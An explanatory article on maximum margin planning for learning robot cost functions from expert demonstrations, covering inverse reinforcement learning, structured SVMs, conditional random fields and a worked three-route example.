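# Maximum margin planning and structured prediction approaches to reward learning

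## Planners, cost functions and the problem of learning costs from demonstrations

Maximum margin planning (MMP) is a method for teaching a robot, or any other system that plans ahead, to plan like a human expert. The expert demonstrates some plans, for instance by driving a vehicle across rough ground, and the method looks for costs under which each demonstrated plan has a lower total cost than every alternative, by a margin. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich published it in 2006. It combines two branches of machine learning: imitation learning, in which programs learn behaviour from demonstrations, and structured prediction, in which they learn to predict whole objects with interdependent parts, such as paths or parse trees. Roboticists have since applied the method and its descendants to off-road vehicles, walking robots and grasp planning.

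### From sensor readings to a path

*An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter of the draft textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic design shared by most robots that navigate open ground. A perception system takes data from cameras and laser scanners, divides the ground into a grid, and gives each cell a list of numbers called a feature vector. Each number is a feature, such as colour, texture, slope, the shape of the cloud of laser returns, or perhaps a label such as "rock". A cost function turns the vector into a single number, low for ground the robot crosses easily and high for ground it should avoid. Applying the cost function to every cell gives a cost map. The planner is an algorithm that then finds the plan with the lowest total cost. On a grid, this is often Dijkstra's algorithm or A*, both of which find the lowest-cost route through a network.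 The robot drives the first short stretch of the route, its sensors detect new ground, and the cycle repeats.

Choosing the costs is the hard step between perception and planning. Perception can draw on computer vision, and search algorithms are old and reliable, but nobody has a theory of how many metres a robot should detour to avoid a patch of tall grass. So engineers set the costs by hand. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search*, call the usual procedure "guess-and-check", in which engineers change some numbers, watch the robot, and change them again. They must tune and validate the costs again whenever a new sensor changes what goes into the cost function or a new planner changes what the costs have to achieve. The textbook chapter, citing a 2010 account by Silver, reports that the cost function code went through more changes and took more engineering effort than any other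 piece of code.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the same complaint about highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, lane changes and distance from the kerb. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could specify the weights. These complaints are engineers' testimony rather than measurements, and the engineers were proposing a replacement, but they had built such systems and knew which parts of the work took the most time.

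### The planning problem in symbols

The standard model of planning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a cost $c(s,a)$ for each state-action pair, and usually a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later costs count for less. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Much of the literature uses rewards, which the planner maximises, instead of costs, which it minimises; a cost is a negative reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. If every action has only one possible outcome, the MDP is a graph, and following a policy from a start to a goal traces a single path.

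A plan's visitation counts, $\mu(s,a)$, record how often it passes through each state-action pair. For a path that never crosses itself, each count is one or zero. For a policy in an environment with random transitions, the counts are expected numbers of visits, with later visits discounted. In both cases, the plan's total cost is the sum over all state-action pairs of each pair's count times its cost.

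Suppose now that the cost function is linear, so that $c(s,a) = w^\top f(s,a)$, where $f(s,a)$ is the feature vector and $w$ a vector of weights. The weights are the same everywhere, so they come out of the sum:

$$\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,w^\top f(s,a) \;=\; w^\top \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,f(s,a) \;=\; w^\top F\mu .$$

Here $F$ is the matrix whose columns are the feature vectors. The cost of a whole plan is therefore the weight vector times the plan's summed features, so two plans with the same summed features have the same cost under any weights.

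For example, a robot can reach its goal through four cells of bush or along ten cells of open track. One feature equals 1 in every cell and so measures distance, and a second equals 1 only in bush. The summed features are (4, 4) for the bush route and (10, 0) for the track. With weights (1, 1), the bush route costs 8 and the track costs 10, so the planner goes through the bush. Changing the weights to (1, 2) raises the cost of the bush route to 12 and leaves the track at 10, so the planner takes the track.

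### Copying actions one at a time

An engineer who doesn't want to tune a cost function might do without one by recording what a driver does in each situation and training a program to do the same. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, did this with a three-layer neural network that took images from a camera and a laser range finder and produced a direction of travel. He trained it on simulated road images, and it then followed real roads on Carnegie Mellon's test vehicle under certain field conditions. His later training procedure, described in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, needed under five minutes of a human driver's reactions and worked on both unpaved single-lane roads and lined multi-lane roads.

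Copying can work, at least where the picture of the road ahead contains nearly everything the decision requires, but errors compound. Suppose the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the human driver meets. If mistakes stayed separate, it would make about $T\varepsilon$ of them over $T$ decisions. But an early mistake takes the car somewhere the driver never went, where there are no training examples and further mistakes are more likely. If a slip ruins every decision after it, the expected number of bad decisions grows roughly as $T^2\varepsilon$, as long as slips are rare. With an error rate of 1%, a drive of 100 decisions would contain one bad decision on average if mistakes stayed separate, and about 37 if each slip ruined the rest. The textbook chapter credits the $T^2\varepsilon$ result to Ross and Bagnell (2010) and illustrates it with a driving game.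 A linear predictor of the player's steering did well on held-out data but left the track three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra data fixed this.

Compounding errors can be remedied without a cost function, though. In the same game, Ross and colleagues let the learner drive while the teacher supplied the correct steering for each situation the car reached, and then retrained the learner on all the data collected so far. Failures fell to nearly zero per lap, but the method requires a teacher to be available throughout training.

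Designing the features is a harder problem. A system that copies actions chooses each one from a description of its current situation. If turning left now leads to a dead end half a kilometre on, some feature of that description has to encode the dead end. The engineer has to design that feature, as Ratliff and colleagues point out, and so still does much of the work that learning was meant to save. They add that even a classifier that agrees with the expert on almost every decision is likely to produce a sequence of actions that never forms a valid path to a distant goal. A planner avoids these problems because it works out the distant consequences itself from costs that describe only the ground in each cell.

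Costs also transfer better than copied behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat Stuart Russell's argument that a slight change in the environment, such as noisier movement, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function remains valid and can be used to plan again.

### The inverse problem and why it is ill-posed

A planner takes costs and finds behaviour that minimises them. Learning costs from demonstrations is the inverse problem of finding the costs that the demonstrated behaviour minimises, given a model of the environment. Kalman posed and solved a version for simple linear control systems in 1964, and control engineers call the problem inverse optimal control. Machine learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a name that comes from Russell's 1998 statement of the problem. The two names cover much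 the same work.

The problem in this form has no unique answer. If every cost is zero, every plan costs zero, so the demonstration is optimal, but so is driving in circles. Doubling all the costs is harmless because it doesn't change which plan is cheapest, but other ambiguities matter. In the toy case above, suppose a driver takes the track. Then $10w_1 \le 4w_1 + 4w_2$, so the bush weight is at least one and a half times the distance weight. Weights of (0, 0), (1, 2) and (1, 100) all satisfy this, and the demonstration supports them equally, but they can lead to different plans on another map. If the way round takes twenty cells of track, the planner goes through the bush under (1, 2), at a cost of 12 against 20, but goes round under (1, 100), because the bush route then costs 404.

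More demonstrations narrow the set of candidate cost functions, but not necessarily to one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that several reward functions typically fit a policy even when it is fully known. They add that inferring preferences from behaviour is also difficult because an algorithm must assume a model of how preferences produce behaviour, and the true relationship in humans is very complex.

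An IRL method needs a further criterion for choosing among the costs that fit the demonstrations. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen et al., 2018) sorts much of the field by that criterion. Most early methods used a margin.

### Two answers available by 2004

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, first characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal, then chose the one that best separates the policy from its competitors. Their method maximises the sum, over all states, of the gap between the value of the expert's action and that of the next-best action, where "value" means the long-term reward from taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards. As Arora and Doshi describe it, the method also penalises large rewards. The constraints and the objective are linear in the rewards, so linear programming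 can solve the problem. A reward of zero everywhere produces no gaps, so maximising the gaps weighs against it. The basic version requires the expert's complete policy, with an action for every state, which cannot be collected from a driver. Ng and Russell also gave a version for the more realistic case where only a limited number of trajectories are observed.

Abbeel and Ng aimed to match the expert's performance rather than recover the true reward. They assumed a reward linear in $k$ features. By the identity above, the value of a policy is then the weight vector times its expected summed features, so a policy whose summed features lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's has a value within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights, of length at most 1, under which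 the expert beats all the policies found so far by the largest margin. It then plans under those weights, adds the resulting policy to the collection, and repeats until the margin falls to $\varepsilon$. Finding the weights is the same quadratic programme that trains a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two sets of points by the widest possible gap. At the end, the algorithm mixes the collected policies by drawing one at random at the start of each run and following it throughout. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of demonstrations sufficient for this depends on the number of features and not on the number of states. The bound is loose, and comes to about 100,000 demonstrations with the 64 features and discount factor of 0.99 from their grid experiments, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible value, and 95% confidence.

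### Many maps and imperfect experts

Both methods work within a single MDP. Field roboticists instead have many maps, each with a path that someone drove between two points. They want one cost function that suits all of these maps and generalizes to terrain nobody has driven. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee does not cover this case, because it applies to the mixture of policies for one MDP and not to any of the weight vectors the algorithm tries.

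Ratliff and colleagues, who were arguing for their own alternative, object that on real problems there is almost never an optimal policy that reproduces the demonstrated feature counts. People rarely act optimally, and the robot's MDP simplifies the world they drive in. Suppose the driver in the toy case covers eleven cells of track where ten would do. No positive weight on distance gives the eleven-cell route a lower cost than the ten-cell one. A mixture of policies can still match the count, for example by taking the ten-cell route nine times out of ten and a twenty-cell route the tenth time. This averages eleven cells, but no single run resembles the driver's. Infinitely many mixtures may match the count equally well, and their behaviour can differ greatly.

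Many distributions over plans can match the demonstrated feature counts. Maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, selects the one with the highest entropy. Maximum margin planning (MMP) had dropped the matching requirement two years earlier. It measures success by how closely the planner's path agrees with the demonstrated one, and it does not assume that the expert was minimising a cost.

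## Structured prediction with margins, 2001 to 2005

MMP took its training objective from programs that read handwriting and parse sentences. Like MMP, these programs have to pick one output from an enormous number, and some wrong outputs are much worse than others. Between 2001 and 2005, several groups worked out how to train such programs on whole outputs. The groups that used margins started from the support vector machine (SVM).

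### From two labels to billions of outputs

A binary SVM labels its two classes $+1$ and $-1$. It computes a score $w^\top x$ and predicts the class from the sign. During training it demands more than the right sign, namely $y_i\,w^\top x_i \ge 1$ for each example $i$. A point lies at distance $|w^\top x|/\|w\|$ from the boundary between the classes, so the shorter the weight vector that meets these demands, the wider the gap. Real data seldom let every demand hold, so the SVM pays for each shortfall:

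$$\min_w \;\tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1-y_i\,w^\top x_i\big).$$

The term inside the sum is the hinge loss. It is zero for a point on the correct side of the boundary by at least the required margin, and it grows linearly as the point moves the wrong way from there. The constant $C$ sets the weight given to shortfalls relative to the width of the margin. A misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the total hinge loss is never smaller than the number of mistakes. Unlike the number of mistakes, it is also convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

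When the output is an eight-letter word instead of a sign, there are $26^8$ possible strings, or about 209 billion, far too many to treat each as a separate class. In *Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables*, Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues (2005) instead score each pair of input $x$ and output $y$ with one linear function, $w^\top\Psi(x,y)$, and predict the output with the highest score. The joint features in the vector $\Psi(x,y)$ describe how the output fits the input. For a parse tree, they count how often the tree uses each grammar rule, so the tree's score is the sum of the scores of its rules. The negative cost of a plan, $-w^\top F\mu$, is a score of the same form.

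Because the score is a sum over parts, a program can find the best output without listing every possible one. For sequences, the Viterbi algorithm works from left to right and, at each position, keeps only the best string ending in each possible letter.

### A margin that grows with the loss

The simplest extension of the SVM requires the correct output to outscore every other output by at least 1. That treats a word with one wrong letter like a word with eight. Taskar, Guestrin and Koller (2003), in *Max-Margin Markov Networks*, made the required margin proportional to the number of wrong letters. Tsochantaridis and colleagues extended the idea to any loss function $\Delta(y_i,y)$ that is zero for the correct output and positive for the rest. The resulting structural SVM solves

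$$\min_{w,\,\xi\ge 0}\;\tfrac12\|w\|^2+\frac{C}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad w^\top\Psi(x_i,y_i)-w^\top\Psi(x_i,y)\;\ge\;\Delta(y_i,y)-\xi_i \;\;\text{for all } i,\,y.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples. Each example $i$ has one slack variable $\xi_i$, shared by all its constraints. This variable is the amount by which the example may fall short of its margins, and the objective penalizes it.

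There are as many constraints as there are outputs, but for a given $w$ they all hold if the hardest one does. The smallest permissible slack is therefore

$$\xi_i(w)=\max_y\big[\Delta(y_i,y)+w^\top\Psi(x_i,y)\big]-w^\top\Psi(x_i,y_i).$$

This is the structured hinge loss. It cannot be negative, because the maximum includes $y_i$ itself, whose loss is zero. It is also never smaller than the loss of the output that the program would actually predict. Write $\hat y$ for that output. Then

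$$\begin{aligned}
\xi_i(w) &\ge \Delta(y_i,\hat y)+w^\top\Psi(x_i,\hat y)-w^\top\Psi(x_i,y_i) && \text{(a maximum is at least its value at } \hat y)\\
w^\top\Psi(x_i,\hat y) &\ge w^\top\Psi(x_i,y_i) && (\hat y \text{ has the highest score})\\
\text{so}\quad \xi_i(w) &\ge \Delta(y_i,\hat y).
\end{aligned}$$

If the structured hinge loss is zero on the training examples, the real loss is therefore zero too. The hinge loss is convex because it is a maximum of functions linear in $w$. The real loss is flat almost everywhere and jumps where the predicted output changes, so it gives an optimiser no direction to follow.

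The bound can be loose. Suppose the correct word is "cat", which scores 5, while "cot" scores 4.5, "dog" scores 3, and all other strings score too low to matter. The program correctly predicts "cat", so its actual loss is 0. With the number of wrong letters as the loss, "cot" gives $1+4.5-5=0.5$ and "dog" gives $3+3-5=1$. The structured hinge loss is therefore 1, and it comes from "dog", although "cot" is far closer to being chosen. When no weights fit every training example, minimising the bound and minimising the loss can therefore favour different weights. Later work on statistical consistency studied this problem.

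### Rescaling the margin or the slack

Tsochantaridis and colleagues call the constraints above margin rescaling, and they proposed an alternative, slack rescaling. It keeps the required margin at 1 and multiplies any shortfall by the loss:

$$w^\top\Psi(x_i,y_i)-w^\top\Psi(x_i,y)\;\ge\;1-\frac{\xi_i}{\Delta(y_i,y)}\qquad\text{for all } y\neq y_i.$$

The slack is again an upper bound on the loss of the predicted output. In the example, "dog" scores 2 below "cat", which satisfies the margin of 1, so it contributes nothing. "Cot" scores only 0.5 below "cat" and contributes $1\times(1-0.5)=0.5$, so training concentrates on the likelier mistake.

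They preferred slack rescaling partly for this reason. In the first version of the work, *Support Vector Machine Learning for Interdependent and Structured Output Spaces*, Tsochantaridis, Hofmann and colleagues (2004) objected that margin rescaling can give a lot of weight to outputs that nobody would confuse with the right one. The 2005 paper adds that slack rescaling does not depend on the units of the loss, since halving $C$ when the loss doubles gives the same weights, whereas margin rescaling needs a more careful balance between the loss and the features. This second objection is fairly mild, because with margin rescaling, doubling both the loss and $C$ doubles the weights, which leaves the ranking of the outputs unchanged.

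Margin rescaling is much easier to compute than slack rescaling when the loss is a sum over parts. Training with margin rescaling has to find the output that maximises loss plus score. If both are sums over letters, the program can add 1 to the score of every wrong letter at every position and run the ordinary Viterbi algorithm, so training uses the same search as prediction. Slack rescaling multiplies the loss of the whole output by its shortfall, and the product doesn't split into parts. A general solution is to find the best output at each possible value of the loss and then compare these outputs. This is practical when the loss takes a few values but becomes awkward when it takes thousands, as it may on a large map.

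The choice between margin and slack rescaling made little difference to accuracy in the 2005 experiments. On a task of finding names in Spanish news text, both had a test error of 5.1%. On parsing short English sentences, margin rescaling scored 88.4 and slack rescaling 88.5 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct tree on which 100 is perfect. In the name-finding task, however, most of the competing outputs that affected the solution differed from the correct one in a single label, so the two methods had little room to differ. A bad path across a map can differ from the demonstrated one in hundreds of cells, so the objection to margin rescaling may be stronger there.

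### Training with a few constraints out of billions

Standard software for quadratic programmes cannot take in billions of constraints. The structural SVM avoids this with a cutting-plane algorithm, which keeps a small working set of constraints for each example. Altun, Tsochantaridis and Hofmann had trained an earlier model this way, described in *Hidden Markov Support Vector Machines* (2003). The general algorithm starts with empty working sets and repeats the following steps:

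1. For one training example, search for the output whose constraint the current weights violate most.
2. If the violation exceeds the example's current slack by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, add that constraint to the working set.
3. Solve the quadratic programme again with only the constraints collected so far, and go on to the next example.

The algorithm stops when a full pass through the examples adds no new constraints. Every constraint then holds to within $\varepsilon$, including the billions that the algorithm never added to the program.

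With margin rescaling, the algorithm adds at most

$$\max\left\{\frac{2n\bar\Delta}{\varepsilon},\;\frac{8C\bar\Delta\bar R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

constraints, where $\bar\Delta$ is the largest possible loss and $\bar R$ the greatest length of a difference between the features of a correct output and those of an alternative. The number of possible outputs doesn't appear. Without constraints, the optimal value of the problem is zero. Each new constraint raises it by at least a fixed amount, and it can never exceed $C\bar\Delta$, an upper limit on what the all-zero weight vector would cost. The argument does assume that the search in the first step really finds the worst violation.

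In the parsing experiment, 4,098 training sentences produced 7,117 constraints under margin rescaling, fewer than two per sentence. Training took 3.5 hours of processor time, only 18% of which was spent solving the quadratic programmes. But the bound still grows with the number of examples. In *Cutting-Plane Training of Structural SVMs*, Joachims, Finley and Yu (2009) reformulated the problem with a single slack variable for the whole training set, so that training time for linear models grew only in proportion to the number of examples.

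Taskar and colleagues handled the constraints differently, by rewriting the problem's dual, an equivalent problem with one variable per constraint. The dual has a variable for every possible output of every example. These variables are nonnegative and sum to $C$ for each example, so they behave like a probability distribution over outputs. Both the score and the loss are sums over single letters and neighbouring pairs, so the dual depends only on the total weight that the distribution puts on each letter at each position and on each neighbouring pair. An eight-letter word therefore requires $8\times26$ letter variables and $7\times26^2$ pair variables, 4,940 in all, instead of 209 billion. Visitation counts play a similar role for plans.

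Extra constraints make the pair variables agree with the letter variables. For chains and trees, the small problem then has the same solution as the large one. If the links between labels form loops, the small problem is only an approximation unless it includes variables for larger groups of labels, which becomes infeasible in densely connected problems. Unlike the cutting-plane method, the rewriting also requires a loss that breaks into the same parts as the features.

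### Conditional random fields

The probabilistic counterpart came slightly earlier. Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira (2001), in *Conditional Random Fields*, gave every output a probability that grows exponentially with its score:

$$p(y\,|\,x)=\frac{\exp\big(w^\top\Psi(x,y)\big)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\exp\big(w^\top\Psi(x,y')\big).$$

Lafferty and colleagues wanted to repair a fault, which they call label bias, in earlier models that assigned probabilities one step at a time. In such a model, each state divides all the probability it receives among its successors. Suppose a model has one chain of states for the word "rib" and another for "rob". After the "r", each chain has only one possible next state, so it passes on all its probability whether the next letter is an "i" or an "o". The model therefore always picks the word that was more common in training. A conditional random field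 (CRF) avoids this by normalising once, over whole sequences, so that evidence late in the sequence can still lower a chain's probability.

Training maximises the probability of the correct outputs, which is the same as minimising

$$-\log p(y_i\,|\,x_i)=\log\sum_y \exp\big(w^\top\Psi(x_i,y)\big)-w^\top\Psi(x_i,y_i).$$

Unlike the structured hinge loss, this uses a smooth sum over all outputs instead of a maximum, and it omits the loss $\Delta$. With the scores in the earlier example, a CRF gives "cat" a probability of about 57%, "cot" 35% and "dog" 8%. Training lowers the scores of both wrong words, and lowers "cot" more strongly because it is more probable, regardless of how many letters each has wrong. The probabilities are also useful in themselves, for instance to flag a word for which no output has a high probability.

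For sequences, the forward-backward algorithm computes the sum efficiently, with one pass in each direction and about as much computation as Viterbi. Taskar, Chatalbashev and colleagues (2005), in *Learning Structured Prediction Models*, applied large-margin training to problems such as matching, where a program pairs up the items of two lists. Large-margin training requires finding only the best pairing, which fast algorithms can do, whereas no efficient exact method is known for summing over all pairings.

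### Handwriting recognition

Taskar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on about 6,100 handwritten words from 150 people. The words averaged eight letters, and each letter was a black-and-white image of 16 by 8 pixels. They split the words into ten parts, trained on each part in turn (about 600 words), and tested on the other nine (about 5,500 words). They measured the share of letters each method got wrong, averaged over the ten runs.

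With pixels as linear features, the max-margin network made 16% fewer errors than a CRF. It did about as well as an SVM that classified each letter in isolation but used a cubic kernel, which in effect adds all products of up to three pixels as features. When the max-margin network also used a cubic kernel, it made 45% fewer errors than the CRF and about 33% fewer than the best earlier approach.

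The 45% figure reflects both margin training and richer features, which the CRF did not use because they would have required too many parameters. The 16% figure is a fairer measure of what margin training adds, but it may not be typical. In the Spanish name-finding task of Tsochantaridis and colleagues, the structural SVM had an error of 5.08% and the CRF 5.17%, too small a difference to matter with only 300 sentences. The experiments make a good case for learning whole outputs and for kernels, but a weaker one for margins over likelihood.

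For robots, the stronger argument for margin methods was computational. A* returns one lowest-cost path, often after examining only part of the map, and does not compute a sum over the other paths. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) adopted the margin-rescaled objective for planning. The input was a map, the output was a plan, and the planner was used to find the most violated constraint.

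## 2006: maximum margin planning

Ratliff and colleagues presented MMP at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2006. Each training example is a map and the route an expert took across it, just as a training example in handwriting recognition is an image and the correct word. The maps can show different places, and the routes can have different starts and goals.

### Maps, demonstrations and alternatives

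Each example $i$ includes an MDP with states, actions and transition probabilities but no costs. A feature matrix $F_i$ holds the feature vector of every state-action pair. Ratliff and colleagues suggest picturing this matrix as a set of maps of the same ground, one showing elevation, another slope and a third vegetation. The visitation counts $\mu_i$ represent the demonstration. A loss vector $l_i$ gives each state-action pair a nonnegative number for how bad it is to go there instead of following the expert. All the examples share one weight vector $w$, so what the method learns on one map transfers to another only through the features.

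Because demonstrations enter as counts, an expert can supply either a single path or a complete policy. The alternatives to the demonstration are all the counts that some policy could produce on the same map. This set, $G_i$, consists of the nonnegative $\mu$ that satisfy, for every state $s'$,

$$\sum_a \mu(s',a)\;=\;b_i(s')+\sum_{s,a}T_i(s'|s,a)\,\mu(s,a),$$

where $b_i(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$. The equation balances departures from a state against starts and arrivals there. The goal is exempt because paths end in it. In discounted problems, the discount factor is folded into the transition probabilities.

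### Margins over every plan

MMP requires the demonstration to be cheaper than every alternative by at least the alternative's loss:

$$w^\top F_i\mu_i \;\le\; w^\top F_i\mu - l_i^\top\mu\qquad\text{for all }\mu\in G_i.$$

This is margin rescaling applied to plans. As in the structural SVM, the constraints all hold if the tightest one does, and each example gets one slack variable for any shortfall. The resulting programme is

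$$\min_{w,\;\xi\ge0}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\beta_i\,\xi_i^{\,q}+\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^\top F_i\mu_i\;\le\;\min_{\mu\in G_i}\big(w^\top F_i-l_i^\top\big)\mu+\xi_i\;\;\text{for all } i.$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. The factors $\beta_i$ can compensate for demonstrations of different lengths, and $q$ is 1 if the programme penalises shortfalls or 2 if it penalises their squares. If $q$ were 1 and a map offered only two routes, with a loss of 1 for the wrong one, the programme would be an ordinary SVM.

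The minimum on the right is a planning problem. The vector $w^\top F_i-l_i^\top$ is the ordinary cost map with each state-action pair's loss subtracted from its cost, and the lowest-cost plan under these altered costs is the one that violates its margin most. An existing planner can find it without modification. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues call this loss-augmented planning and describe it as a handicap imposed during training. Subtracting the loss lowers the cost of departing from the demonstration, so the ordinary costs have to favour the demonstration strongly before the planner will follow it.

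### Choosing the loss

Loss-augmented planning works only if the loss is a sum over state-action pairs, because the loss is added to the cost map and the planner sums the costs of individual steps. One such loss is the number of cells a plan visits that the expert did not, which assigns 0 to each cell on the demonstrated path and 1 to each cell off it. A loss of 1 for any path that differs from the demonstration, however long the departure, can't be added to the map. To count it only once, the state would have to record whether the path had already left the expert's route, and it doesn't. The fraction of a path's cells that lie off the route can't be added either, because the amount each wrong cell contributes depends on the length of the whole path.

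For general MDPs, Ratliff and colleagues suggest penalising either actions that differ from the expert's in states the expert reaches, or entry into states the expert avoids. Both penalties are sums over state-action pairs.

Counting cells is a crude measure of loss on a fine grid. Suppose an expert draws a path 100 cells long, one cell left of the middle of a wide road. A plan down the middle shares no cells with it, so its loss is 100, the same as for a plan through 100 cells of swamp. MMP would then push for a margin of 100 in favor of the expert's path, although the left side and middle of the road have nearly identical features. With a smoothed loss that rises from 0 on the path to 1 some distance away, a cell next to the path might have a loss of 0.05, and the required margin would fall to 5. Ratliff and colleagues found "somewhat better performance" with smoothing, but gave no figures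 for the gain. They later explained that it helps when the demonstrations contain noise, as hand-drawn paths usually do.

### Value functions make the programme compact

The minimum over $G_i$ still covers every plan on the map. A grid of 100 by 100 cells has more than $10^{58}$ routes between opposite corners, even if every step must go right or up. Ratliff and colleagues removed the minimum with the technique that Taskar and colleagues had used for letters and words.

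Costs and flow equations are both linear in $\mu$, so the minimum is a linear programme. Its dual, which has the same optimal value, contains one variable $v(s)$ for each state:

$$\min_{\mu\in G_i}\big(w^\top F_i-l_i^\top\big)\mu\;=\;\max_{v}\;\sum_s b_i(s)\,v(s),$$

$$\text{where}\quad v(s)\;\le\;\big(w^\top F_i-l_i^\top\big)_{s,a}+\sum_{s'}T_i(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\quad\text{for all } s,a.$$

For each action in a state, the inequality requires the state's value to be at most the action's augmented cost plus the expected value of the next state, with the goal's value fixed at zero. The largest values that satisfy all the inequalities are the lowest augmented costs of reaching the goal from each state, which dynamic programming also computes.

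Exchanging a minimum for a maximum makes the constraint much easier to write down. With the minimum on the right-hand side, the demonstration must beat every plan. With the maximum there, a single value function that is high enough proves that it does. The programme can therefore drop the maximum and search for the value functions together with the weights:

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{w,\,\xi,\,v}\quad&\frac1n\sum_i\beta_i\,\xi_i^{\,q}+\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2\\
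\text{subject to}\quad&w^\top F_i\mu_i\;\le\;\sum_s b_i(s)\,v_i(s)+\xi_i &&\text{for all } i,\\
&v_i(s)\;\le\;\big(w^\top F_i-l_i^\top\big)_{s,a}+\sum_{s'}T_i(s'|s,a)\,v_i(s') &&\text{for all } i,s,a.
\end{aligned}$$

The number of constraints now grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs. If each cell of the 100 by 100 grid connects to its eight neighbours, one map contributes just under 80,000 constraints.

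Standard software can solve a programme of this form, but doing so is at least as hard as solving the linear programme for a single MDP, and planners such as A* can solve many MDPs much faster than that. Ratliff and colleagues report that an unconstrained version of MMP often quickly solved path-planning problems that were too large even to represent in a general quadratic programming solver.

### The unconstrained objective

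As in the structural SVM, each slack at the optimum equals the violation it has to cover. Substituting the violation for the slack gives

$$R(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\beta_i\Big(w^\top F_i\mu_i-\min_{\mu\in G_i}\big(w^\top F_i-l_i^\top\big)\mu\Big)^{q}+\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2 .$$

The expression in the large brackets is the structured hinge loss. As with words and parse trees, it is never smaller than the loss of the plan the ordinary planner would choose. Ratliff and colleagues wrote the expression in terms of rewards, which reverses the signs and turns the minimum into a maximum. *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2007) stated the $q=1$ version for structured outputs in general.

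$R(w)$ requires only that the planner return a minimum-cost plan. *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, a project summary by Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues, therefore defines the method as applicable to any planner that minimises a cost over paths, and gives A*, Dijkstra's algorithm and MDP solvers as examples.

$R(w)$ is convex but has kinks where the cheapest augmented plan changes, so MMP minimises it with subgradients. With $q=1$ and $\beta_i=1$, and leaving out the penalty on the weights, the subgradient for one example is $F_i(\mu_i-\mu_i^*)$, the summed features of the demonstration $\mu_i$ minus those of the cheapest augmented plan $\mu_i^*$. A step against the subgradient lowers the cost of features that the demonstration contains more of and raises the cost of those that the augmented plan contains more of.

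### An example with three routes

Suppose a map offers three routes to the goal, and each route's only features are its numbers of road cells and grass cells. The expert takes route D, which has 6 road cells. Route A crosses 4 grass cells. Route B follows the first 3 road cells of D and then the last 2 grass cells of A. The loss counts cells off the demonstrated route, so it is 0 for D, 4 for A and 2 for B.

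Training starts with weights of 1 for road and 1 for grass. The ordinary costs are 6, 4 and 5, so the planner would choose A. Subtracting the losses leaves 6 for D, 0 for A and 3 for B. Route A is the worst violator, and the hinge loss is $6-0=6$. The summed features of D and A are (6, 0) and (0, 4), which differ by (6, −4). A step of size 0.1 without any penalty on the weights changes them to

$$(1,\,1)-0.1\times(6,\,-4)=(0.4,\,1.4).$$

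| Weights (road, grass) | Costs of D, A, B | Augmented costs of D, A, B | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 6, 4, 5 | 6, 0, 3 | 6 |
| (0.4, 1.4) | 2.4, 5.6, 4 | 2.4, 1.6, 2 | 0.8 |
| (0.1, 1.8) | 0.6, 7.2, 3.9 | 0.6, 3.2, 1.9 | 0 |

After one step, the ordinary planner chooses the demonstration, D, so training without the loss would stop here. With the loss, A still has the lowest augmented cost. Its cost is 3.2 higher than D's, but the required margin is 4, so it violates the margin by 0.8.

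The next step, in the same direction, changes the weights to (−0.2, 1.8). The road now has a negative cost, which A* cannot handle. On a map with loops, circling on the road could lower a route's cost indefinitely. Negative costs would also invalidate the estimate of remaining cost that A* relies on. MMP therefore projects the weights back onto the permitted set after each step. If the features are nonnegative, the simplest projection raises any weight that is too low to a set minimum. Raising the road weight to a minimum of 0.1 gives (0.1, 1.8). D now costs 6.6 less than A and 3.3 less than B, so both margins hold.

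A* has the same problem with the augmented costs, since subtracting a loss of 1 from a cell that costs 0.1 also gives a negative number. In this example, only grass cells have a loss, and their augmented costs never fall below zero. On a map with roads that the expert did not take, either the cost floor must be higher or the loss must be smaller. The quadratic programme automatically excludes weights that give a loop a negative total augmented cost, because no value function can satisfy its inequalities around such a loop.

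The example also shows why the objective penalises large weights. Multiplying (0.4, 1.4) by 1.25 gives (0.5, 1.75), which meets both margins exactly without changing the lowest-cost route on any map. If the objective did not penalise such scaling, the margins would exclude almost nothing. With the penalty, the method looks for the smallest weights that meet the margins. For a road weight of at least 0.1, these are (0.1, 1.15), which make a grass cell cost as much as 11.5 road cells.

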